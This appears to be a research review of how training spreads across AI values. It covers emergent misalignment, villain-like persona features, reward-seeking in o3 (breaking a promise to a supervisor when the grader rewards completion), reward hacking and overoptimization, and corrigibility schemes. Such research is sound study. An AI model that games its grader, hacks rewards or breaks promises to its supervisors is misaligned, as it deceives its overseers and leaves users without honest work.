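Soubki and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic with such hints and rewarded only correct answers. The formula closely predicted how much the model's tendency to follow wrong hints would change. But the formula is a mathematical identity, a version of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, so it doesn't explain why training on one kind of prompt changes answers to very different prompts. A shared direction could be part of that explanation.

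### Bad advice that spreads

The best-known case of such spreading is *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow fine-tuning produces broad bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model began praising dictators and recommending crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

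Nadaf looked for a shared cause in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. The model read the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and after one describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in activations gave four directions for each of four subject areas, including code and sports. The average overlap between subject areas' sets of directions was 0.51, where identical sets would score 1 and random sets 0.0008.

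Blocking these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. Blocking random directions changed nothing. Nadaf also found that spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects increased broad misalignment, as we would expect if training on each subject changed the same structure.

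The blocking result is weaker than it looks, because the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, and that may be the only reason it stayed aligned. The injection result doesn't have this problem, but the shared structure has several dimensions rather than a single line from bad to good. In the one model Nadaf tested, the contrast between insecure code and security lessons did not reappear in ordinary answers. Both kinds of training produced a few misaligned answers, and the security lessons produced slightly more.

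### How far the misalignment reaches

Earlier work by Soligo and colleagues had found that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets developed nearly the same misalignment direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, show that this depends on the datasets. They computed a misalignment direction for each fine-tuned model and compared the directions between models that started from the same base:

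| Base model | Training data compared | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Bad medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

The unpopular tastes included a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The similarity of 0.80 vanished when the researchers rewrote the same tastes as computer functions, so the direction depends heavily on the form of the training data. The 0.80 therefore may not reflect a very general scale that covers both dangerous medicine and bad music. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

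Li and colleagues also measured how far the misalignment spread. They gave fine-tuned models 822 prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and had another model rate how evil the answers were. The further a prompt was from the training data, measured in the original model's activations, the less evil the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. For models without the harmful training, the correlation was close to zero.

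This decline with distance is compatible with a shared direction. Training might teach a model to move along that direction only when a prompt resembles the training data, and the movement could then affect every value at stake in the prompt. The near-zero similarities are harder to reconcile with a shared direction, and at least in these models, no single direction accounts for every case of emergent misalignment.

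Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found an intermediate pattern in which misalignment was broad but uneven. Narrow training shifted the activations for training prompts and unrelated test prompts in moderately to highly similar ways. They also varied the training schedule, looking for one that taught the narrow task equally well with less broad damage, but didn't find a strong example. This bears on the second step of the argument because it suggests that training may favour the broad change even when a local one would fit the data.

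### A scale of goodness or a villain

The shared structure might represent a kind of character instead of an amount of goodness. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature, found with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into many separate features. It was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the training text and on jailbreak prompts that tried to change the assistant's character. In the paper's interpretation, the feature represents a simulated character with consistent traits, not any one trait.

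Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features for safety and for being an assistant. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models close to their original rates of misalignment. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

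If training teaches a model to play a villain, the model can become cruel and deceitful but stay brave, eloquent and good at chess. If training lowers a single scale of goodness, those other qualities should decline too. In Nadaf's experiment, blocking the shared directions raised the average alignment score by 59 points out of 100 but raised coherence by only about 10. The misaligned model had therefore lost much less coherence than alignment, which fits the villain explanation better. The security-course control also fits that explanation, since the same code can come from a teacher or a saboteur.

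*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then used two methods to steer the fine-tuned model along an honesty direction taken from the original model. These raised honesty to 79.4% and 74.6%, well above its original level, but reduced misaligned answers only to 24.2% and 20.8%. This partial repair suggests that honesty and the other damaged values overlap but do not lie on one scale, because raising honesty that far on a shared scale should have repaired the rest too.

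Li and colleagues reject the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to an evil character. Evilness fell with distance from the harmful training data in the fine-tuned model, but not in a model prompted to play an evil character. This difference counts against a complete switch, although a model might adopt a character more fully for some prompts than for others. The difference also matches an earlier result from Gilg and colleagues, whose preference probe worked across characters created by prompts but failed on a model fine-tuned to be sadistic. A more direct test would be to fine-tune a model on bad advice, then measure virtues that villains often have, such as courage and loyalty. A fall in those virtues would favour a general value scale.

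### Training one value at a time

Harmful datasets change many things at once. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic experiment with 66 desirable values, such as giving honest feedback on creative work and preferring reversible actions. The values came from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its models should behave. They trained separate copies of a model, each on one of 49 values, and measured how the training changed adherence to all 66. This gave a 49-by-66 matrix of effects for each of eight combinations of base model and training method.

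Each entry is the change in how often a model follows a value, divided by the largest change possible in that direction. If a model follows a value in 40% of test scenarios before training and 70% afterwards, the entry is (0.7 − 0.4)/0.6 = 0.5, because the rate could have risen by at most 0.6. If the rate instead falls to 20%, the entry is (0.2 − 0.4)/0.4 = −0.5, because it could have fallen by at most 0.4.

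Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these effects. For each value, they computed a direction from the difference between the model's activations on responses that supported the value and on responses that opposed it. The more similar two directions were, the more training on one value tended to raise the other, with a correlation of 0.45 for the best activation-based methods. The correlation was only 0.05 when they instead used the similarity of the values' written descriptions. No symmetric measure of similarity could have exceeded 0.89, because training on value A can affect value B more than training on B affects A. Activations therefore partly predict how training spreads, but they leave much of the pattern unexplained.

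A correlation of 0.45 doesn't show that the values share one scale. If the matrix were one-dimensional, every row would be a multiple of every other row. Suppose training on honesty raises caution by 0.4 and warmth by 0.2. If training on rigour raises caution by 0.2, it would have to raise warmth by 0.1. If it lowered warmth instead, the matrix would have at least two dimensions. Liu and colleagues don't test this in their main analysis. They also sorted a larger set of 266 values into four groups (attunement, rigour, stewardship and integrity), but they set the number of groups themselves, so the grouping doesn't show how many dimensions there are.

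The test's design would also tend to hide a general scale of goodness. Each scenario forced a choice between two of the 66 values, so a model could usually follow one only by neglecting the other. If training made a model better in every respect, the results would barely show it. Researchers could look for such an improvement by adding scenarios that set each value against something plainly bad, such as laziness or spite.

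### Separate aims that come apart

Keeping values separate doesn't prevent misgeneralization. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past enemies to collect a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent got a reward of 10 for collecting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and often missed it.

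An agent could have separate values for coins and for reaching the end and still fail in this way. During training it always achieves both or neither, so any two values that add up to 10 predict its reward perfectly. If it learns 3 for the coin and 7 for the end, it will run past a coin in the middle of a level. The maze agent that headed for both the cheese and the top-right corner seems to have learned two aims from a single reward.

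Adding training signals wouldn't necessarily help. If engineers rewarded collecting coins and avoiding enemies separately, the coin signal would still arrive only at the right-hand wall, and the agent could still mistake the wall for the goal. More varied levels do help. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of each level, the agent learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and over 250 new environments, and found that salient features drive how agents' goals generalize.

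Separate values may limit the effect of each error without making errors less common. Suppose each value estimate has a 10% chance of tracking a stand-in, such as the wall, instead of its intended target. An agent with three independent estimates has a 27% chance of getting at least one wrong, compared with 10% for an agent with one. But an error in one of the three distorts only one aim, whereas an error in a single shared estimate can distort every choice. Which agent is safer depends on whether one distorted aim is enough to cause serious harm.

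### Pressure towards one general aim

Training may also push a model towards a single aim that serves in every task. *Reward-seeking* means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards, where the grader is whatever process scores the model's work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) argues that continued reinforcement learning makes this more likely, because tracking what the grader rewards earns high scores in many environments. Honesty and tidy code matter to a reward-seeker only if it believes the grader rewards them, so one mistaken belief about the grader could change how it treats many values.

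Reward-seekers are hard to detect because they behave like well-intentioned models whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed by fine-tuning two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership preferred finishing the task. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a coding task.

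The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from two points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the main effect was that believing in an honest grader made it honest. Across 14 coding tests about style, such as whether to use double or single quotation marks, the model also sided with the grader more often as training went on. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little.

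These results show that beliefs about the grader came to influence several kinds of behaviour, but not that the model had a single internal scale of expected reward. It could have learned a separate rule for each kind of task. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does in particular settings rather than a fixed trait.

Variety in training environments might matter because it reduces the training each environment-specific skill gets. Suppose developers split 1,000 training updates evenly across environments. A skill specific to one environment gets 100 updates if there are 10 environments, but only one if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere, such as working out what the grader rewards, gets all 1,000 updates in both cases. *Physics of RL* develops this idea in a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even when it is very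 rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more or less common, which could help researchers test such arguments.

The toy model's result differs from CoinRun's, where more varied training corrected the error, because variety helps only when it makes the error lose reward. In CoinRun, an agent that runs to the wall loses reward once the coin is moved elsewhere. But as Højmark and colleagues point out, adding environments can't penalize a model that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as it predicts the grader correctly.

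Reward-seeking is not inevitable, though. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as one of a family of motivations that training could favour equally, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied Højmark and colleagues' method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. The o3 results may therefore depend on features of that training run, such as its scale or its mix of tasks.

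### Good training may spread too

A direction that spreads bad training could also spread good training. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) describe how OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward traits such as truthfulness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) in realistic situations, and found improvements on several alignment tests. In their replication, 100 training steps on GPT-OSS-20B improved those traits in subject areas the training hadn't covered. The model also did better on alignment tests and was less affected by prompts telling it to play a harmful character. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their synthetic training data was too poor for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

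Like emergent misalignment, this broad improvement could come from a value scale, a helpful character or correlated traits. Other results are hard to explain with a single scale. Ibrahim and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, trained models to be warmer and more empathetic, and the models became more sycophantic and made substantially more errors. If warmth and accuracy lay on one scale of goodness, training for warmth should have made the models more accurate.

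Liu and colleagues also tested whether related values support one another. They trained Qwen-3-8B on 64 sets of six values, then inserted text that violated those values into the model's side of the conversation and checked whether its next reply returned to them. Models trained on values with similar activation directions were more likely to return (correlation 0.43), while similarity between the values' descriptions had no significant effect. Developers might therefore get more robust behaviour by training related values together. But an attack that undermines one value in such a group could also weaken the others, and the experiment did not test for this because it measured only whether a model recovered.

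## Whether a single score causes extreme tradeoffs

Vamplew and colleagues argue that building general AI around a scalar reward greatly increases the risk of harm. The usual fear is an extreme tradeoff. This can happen because the score leaves out an aim, because it trades one aim for another at a constant rate, or because it measures an aim imperfectly and the agent optimizes hard enough to find the cases where the measure is wrong. These causes need different remedies, though people often conflate them.

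### An aim missing from the score

Suppose a household robot has 12 hours a week to divide among cooking, cleaning and looking after the dog. To its owner, each activity is worth the square root of the hours spent on it, and the total value is the sum. The best plan is four hours each, worth 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. If the robot's score leaves out the dog, the robot cooks for six hours, cleans for six and ignores the dog. The true value falls to √6 + √6 + 0, or about 4.9.

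*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In its model, a person wants more of several attributes, limited resources force tradeoffs between them, and each attribute has a minimum. A robot maximizes a score that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of those. If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score is at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could raise its score by giving up a little more of a missing attribute.

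Optimization can help at first. If the robot starts with two hours of cooking, two of cleaning and eight with the dog, the true value is about 5.7. As it moves hours from the dog equally to cooking and cleaning, the value climbs to 6 and then drops to 4.9. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in a simulated recommendation system whose designers valued ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally. When the score covered only revenue and engagement, the true value rose briefly, levelled off and fell. Whichever two attributes the score included, the true value eventually ended up below its starting point.

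Leaving something out of the score does not always do harm. If the owner valued an hour of every activity equally, the total would be 12 even with no time for the dog. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can grow without limit under two conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, which tends to happen when extra units of each attribute become less valuable or harder to produce. A missing attribute must also be able to fall far enough, which is possible for a bank balance but not for hours, since hours can't go below zero. Suppose x units of a good are worth 1 − 2^(−x), and an agent can move units freely between two goods that both start at 0. If its score counts only one of them, moving ten units to that good raises its value from 0 to almost 1 and lowers the other's from 0 to −1,023.

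Changing the shape of the score doesn't solve this problem. The robot that ignored the dog was already maximizing a sum of square roots, √cooking + √cleaning. If a value vector has entries only for cooking and cleaning, every plan on its Pareto front also gives the dog no time, and under the worst-aim rule, the robot spends six hours on each task.

Protecting whatever the score leaves out would help. If the robot keeps unmentioned attributes as they are, any rise in a suitably chosen score is a real gain. But engineers would then have to protect attributes they haven't listed. A person could also update the score as the robot works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that combining these remedies reaches the best possible state, under some assumptions about the shape of the true value and the constraints. At each stage, the person bases the score on the attributes where an extra unit currently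 adds the most and the least value for the resources it uses, and the robot keeps the others unchanged.

Suppose the robot spends one hour cooking, four cleaning and seven with the dog. An extra hour is worth most for cooking and least for the dog, so the owner scores those two. The robot then splits the eight hours for cooking and the dog equally, so all three tasks get four hours. The method depends on an owner who knows what matters at each stage and a robot that doesn't obstruct the updates. The NeurIPS meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) also raised a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings.

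### Constant exchange rates

A score that leaves nothing out can still produce lopsided choices. Suppose the robot divides its 12 hours between cooking and cleaning, and earns 1 point for each hour of cooking and 1.01 for each hour of cleaning. Spending all 12 hours cleaning scores 12.12 and an even split scores 12.06, so a 1% difference in the weights is enough to make the robot never cook.

With a *concave* score, each extra unit adds less than the one before. If the robot maximizes √cooking + 1.01√cleaning, it cooks for about 5.94 hours and cleans for about 6.06. This score is also a single number and has the same weights, but its shape is different.

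Whether the all-cleaning plan is an extreme tradeoff depends on how the owner values cleaning and cooking. The robot gives up one hour of cooking for each hour of cleaning it gains. If the owner values each activity by the square root of its hours, spending the last hour on cleaning instead of cooking adds about 0.15 of value from cleaning and loses 1 from cooking. But if the owner would accept either activity in place of the other, the all-cleaning plan is correct.

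A linear score also doesn't always lead to all-or-nothing choices. In the recommendation example, suppose there are two attributes, and limited attention and screen space restrict the sum of their squares to 100. Each extra unit of one attribute then requires giving up more of the other than the last unit did. With weights of 1 and 1.01, the best mix is 7.04 of the first and 7.11 of the second. All-or-nothing choices require the attributes to trade off at a constant rate both in the score and in the available options.

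*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) proposes training language models on concave scores. Pihlakas and two other researchers had already tested such scores on simple reinforcement learning agents. Their *soft maximin* rule gives most weight to whichever aim is doing worst, without ignoring the rest. A positive amount x contributes ln(1 + x) to the total, and a negative amount contributes 1 − e^(−x). A plan worth 10 for speed and −3 for safety scores 2.4 − 19.1 = −16.7, while a plan worth 1 on each scores 1.4. A plain sum would rank the first plan higher, by 7 to 2.

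In one test, an agent needed food and drink from different places. With a plain sum, it settled on one resource to avoid travelling, whereas concave scores made it alternate. The researchers then added gold and made it 16 times as rewarding as at first. The soft maximin agent spent more than six times as long collecting gold as an agent with an older concave score, which capped the value of any gain, and it gave up only a little food and drink. A concave score can therefore keep an agent from neglecting one resource without making it ignore large gains from another.

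In another test, agents had to deliver bottles without leaving any broken ones behind. The soft maximin agent eventually did as well as one with a thresholded lexicographic rule, and it made fewer mistakes while learning. The lexicographic agent sometimes stopped doing anything useful, because its random exploration made every action that would finish the task too risky. But it did better than the soft maximin agent in a box-pushing task. The results also changed when the researchers rescaled the rewards. Concave scores are sensitive to units. If engineers measured safety in units ten times as large, a safety score of −3 would become −0.3, and its penalty would shrink from 19.1 to 0.35.

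### Optimizing an imperfect measure

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this happens in language models. Early in training, high scores correlate with real quality. Later, the model finds unusual answers whose scores depend mostly on superficial features.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a small example to show why a useful score can still fail. A model gives one of three answers, each scored 60% on true quality and 40% on an irrelevant feature.

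| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Irrelevant feature | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The score usually works, because it ranks A above B and the model rarely gives C. Suppose a developer has the model write several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. More answers mean stronger optimization:

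| Answers written | Average score of the one kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 5 | 0.618 | 0.843 |
| 10 | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 100 | 0.637 | 0.466 |

The score keeps rising, but quality peaks and then falls sharply as C becomes likely to appear. Making the score concave doesn't prevent this. If the score uses the square roots of quality and the irrelevant feature, the three answers score 0.75, 0.68 and 0.78, so C still scores highest.

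*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how Gao and colleagues measured this effect in language models. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. Optimizing for a smaller model's score almost always raised that score but raised the gold score only up to a point. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem.

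*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of overoptimization in composite reward models, which combine scores for different aspects of an answer. Each component has a point beyond which raising its score stops helping. These points shift with the correlation between the components, so a limit that developers find for one component alone may be wrong for the combination. The paper proposes constrained training that keeps each component within its useful range.

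Developers need a trusted measure, such as a gold model, to find these limits. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) applied the method to a single reward model by first training a chatbot to maximize that model's score without restraint, then comparing the results with a gold model.

Rubrics don't prevent over-optimization either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) followed a model trained on medical rubrics and tested it on a different set of medical questions. Its gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the score it was trained to improve kept rising, to 72%. In science, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. The proposed remedy randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty criteria before training.

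### When the easier reward wins

Rewards that are sound individually can also produce an extreme tradeoff when developers add them together. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with one reward for correct answers to mathematics problems and another for short answers. When they simply added the two rewards, the model scored 0.220 on pass@4, which allows four attempts at each problem. When they rewarded short answers only if they were also correct, the model scored 0.581, and its answers were still 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone.

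Other models made similar sacrifices. A smaller Qwen model trained on the summed score answered a question about a remainder in eight tokens, with no working, and got it wrong. Models rewarded for fast programs wrote programs that exited immediately without solving the problem.

Short answers are much easier to produce than correct ones. Suppose careful work solves a problem 30% of the time but is never short, while a guess is always short and never right. If correctness and brevity are each worth 1 point, careful work averages 0.3 and guessing scores 1. Li and colleagues prove, in a simplified model of training, that the agent ends up guessing under any rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives credit for either one alone. This holds even if the agent is initially more likely to work carefully than to guess. The result covers concave rules such as √correctness + √brevity, which also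 gives a short wrong answer a score of 1.

Lowering the weight on the easier reward only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another. This may be because problems vary in difficulty. If brevity is worth a tenth as much as a correct answer, guessing still earns more than careful work on any problem the model solves less than 10% of the time.

Rewarding brevity only when the answer is correct removes this incentive at every level of difficulty. Liu and colleagues had done the same with their length reward. The combined reward is still a single number, but brevity can no longer make up for a wrong answer. Li and colleagues decide which reward should have priority by training the model briefly on each one alone and choosing the one that changes its behaviour least. They expect easily exploited rewards to cause large shifts. Correctness caused the smallest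 change in every setting they tested.

### Aims with a set point

Another way to limit tradeoffs is to give an aim a target, so that too much is as bad as too little, as with body temperature. Targets can also reduce the damage from an omitted aim. If four hours each of cooking and cleaning are enough, the household robot has no reason to spend the remaining four hours on more cooking or cleaning, though it has no reason to spend them on the dog either.

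Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested whether language models keep to such targets. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ten times on each of several tasks, with 100 steps per run. Both are small models that newer ones have long surpassed. In one task, the model chose at each step how much to add to each of two levels, which also drifted at random. It earned 1 point per unit added and lost 10 points per unit of deviation once a level was more than 10 away from its target of 100. The model received these rewards as separate scores, with no total.

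Both models could usually keep a single level near its target. With two levels, they often kept both near their targets for a while and then let one rise far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 15 units to the second level at step 31 and kept increasing the amount, with a few interruptions, until it added 325 at step 99. By then the level was 10,984 above its target. That step earned 325 points for consumption and incurred about 110,000 in penalties. The model could have added nothing and waited for the level to drift down.

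In another task, the model split units between two resources, each with diminishing returns, and was penalized for imbalance. From step 11 of one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all ten units into the first resource at every step. By the last step, those units earned about 0.9 points but would have earned 6.3 in the second resource. The imbalance penalty had reached 460. Hinting in the instructions that balance was beneficial improved performance but didn't eliminate such failures.

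The models therefore made extreme tradeoffs even though the rewards were separate and had the right shape. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that training on linear sums might have taught the models to pursue one aim at the expense of others. But the sum of the displayed rewards favored stopping, since 325 minus 110,000 is a large loss. GPT-4o mini must have been ignoring the penalty or responding to something other than the rewards.

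The models may instead be imitating their own earlier actions, a simpler explanation that Pihlakas and Kuriakose also consider. In a harvesting task, GPT-4o mini repeated the amounts 2, 3 and 4 long after the supply had reached its maximum. The study doesn't report how often each failure occurred, and it didn't include larger models. To test the explanation based on linear sums, researchers would have to train one copy of a model on a linear score and another on a concave score, then compare them on these tasks.

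### Putting safety first

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks an agent's five aims instead of balancing them. In order of priority, the aims are deferring to a person, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and being useful. The agent combines them in a weighted sum, although Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic. The sum enforces the ranking because each aim's score has a limited range and the weights are far enough apart.

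Suppose the weights are 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, and usefulness ranges from −1 to 1. Deference scores 1 if the agent waits for approval and −1 if it acts without it, so acting without approval lowers the total score by 20 points. The agent could gain at most 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for avoiding irreversible effects and 2 for usefulness. These add up to 19, so the agent always waits.

Nayebi also proves that no single reward can make an agent corrigible throughout a certain class of environments. In that class, catastrophes produce positive reward, and the agent can get more than twice as much reward by tampering with it as from any genuine action. These are faults in what the reward measures, and they would remain if developers split the same reward into several entries. Nayebi's solution also produces a single number, but it includes safety aims that the faulty reward lacked.

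When the agent faces a single decision, the design tolerates some error in what it has learned, and the maximum chance of a safety failure grows in proportion to that error. The theorem for longer tasks requires much more. Each safety aim must outweigh the lower ones by a margin greater than

2Mγ/(1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor and M is the sum of the weights, with the weight on usefulness multiplied by its maximum. The margin for avoiding irreversible effects can't exceed that aim's own weight, which is less than a quarter of M because three other aims have larger weights. The condition therefore holds only if γ is below 1/9, so the theorem covers only agents that care very little about anything beyond the next step.

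Strict priority also creates extreme tradeoffs, as when the safety-first robot refused the cleared corridor. Suppose a fire starts while the robot's owner is asleep. Putting the fire out at once scores 1 for usefulness, and waiting for approval scores −1. The robot waits, because acting would gain 2 points for usefulness but lose 20 for deference. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the requirements for corrigibility in a single decision and still do more harm than good on average.

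Nayebi replies that the full design avoids this outcome under two assumptions. The person must switch the agent off whenever letting it continue looks worse than stopping it, and stopping it must be harmless on average. The agent's expected usefulness is then at least zero. This is a weak guarantee, since a robot that never did anything useful or harmful would also meet it. The assumptions also fail in the fire, because the owner is asleep and inaction is harmful. Engineers could let the robot act without approval when waiting would do enough harm, but they would then have to decide how much usefulness justifies overriding a person.
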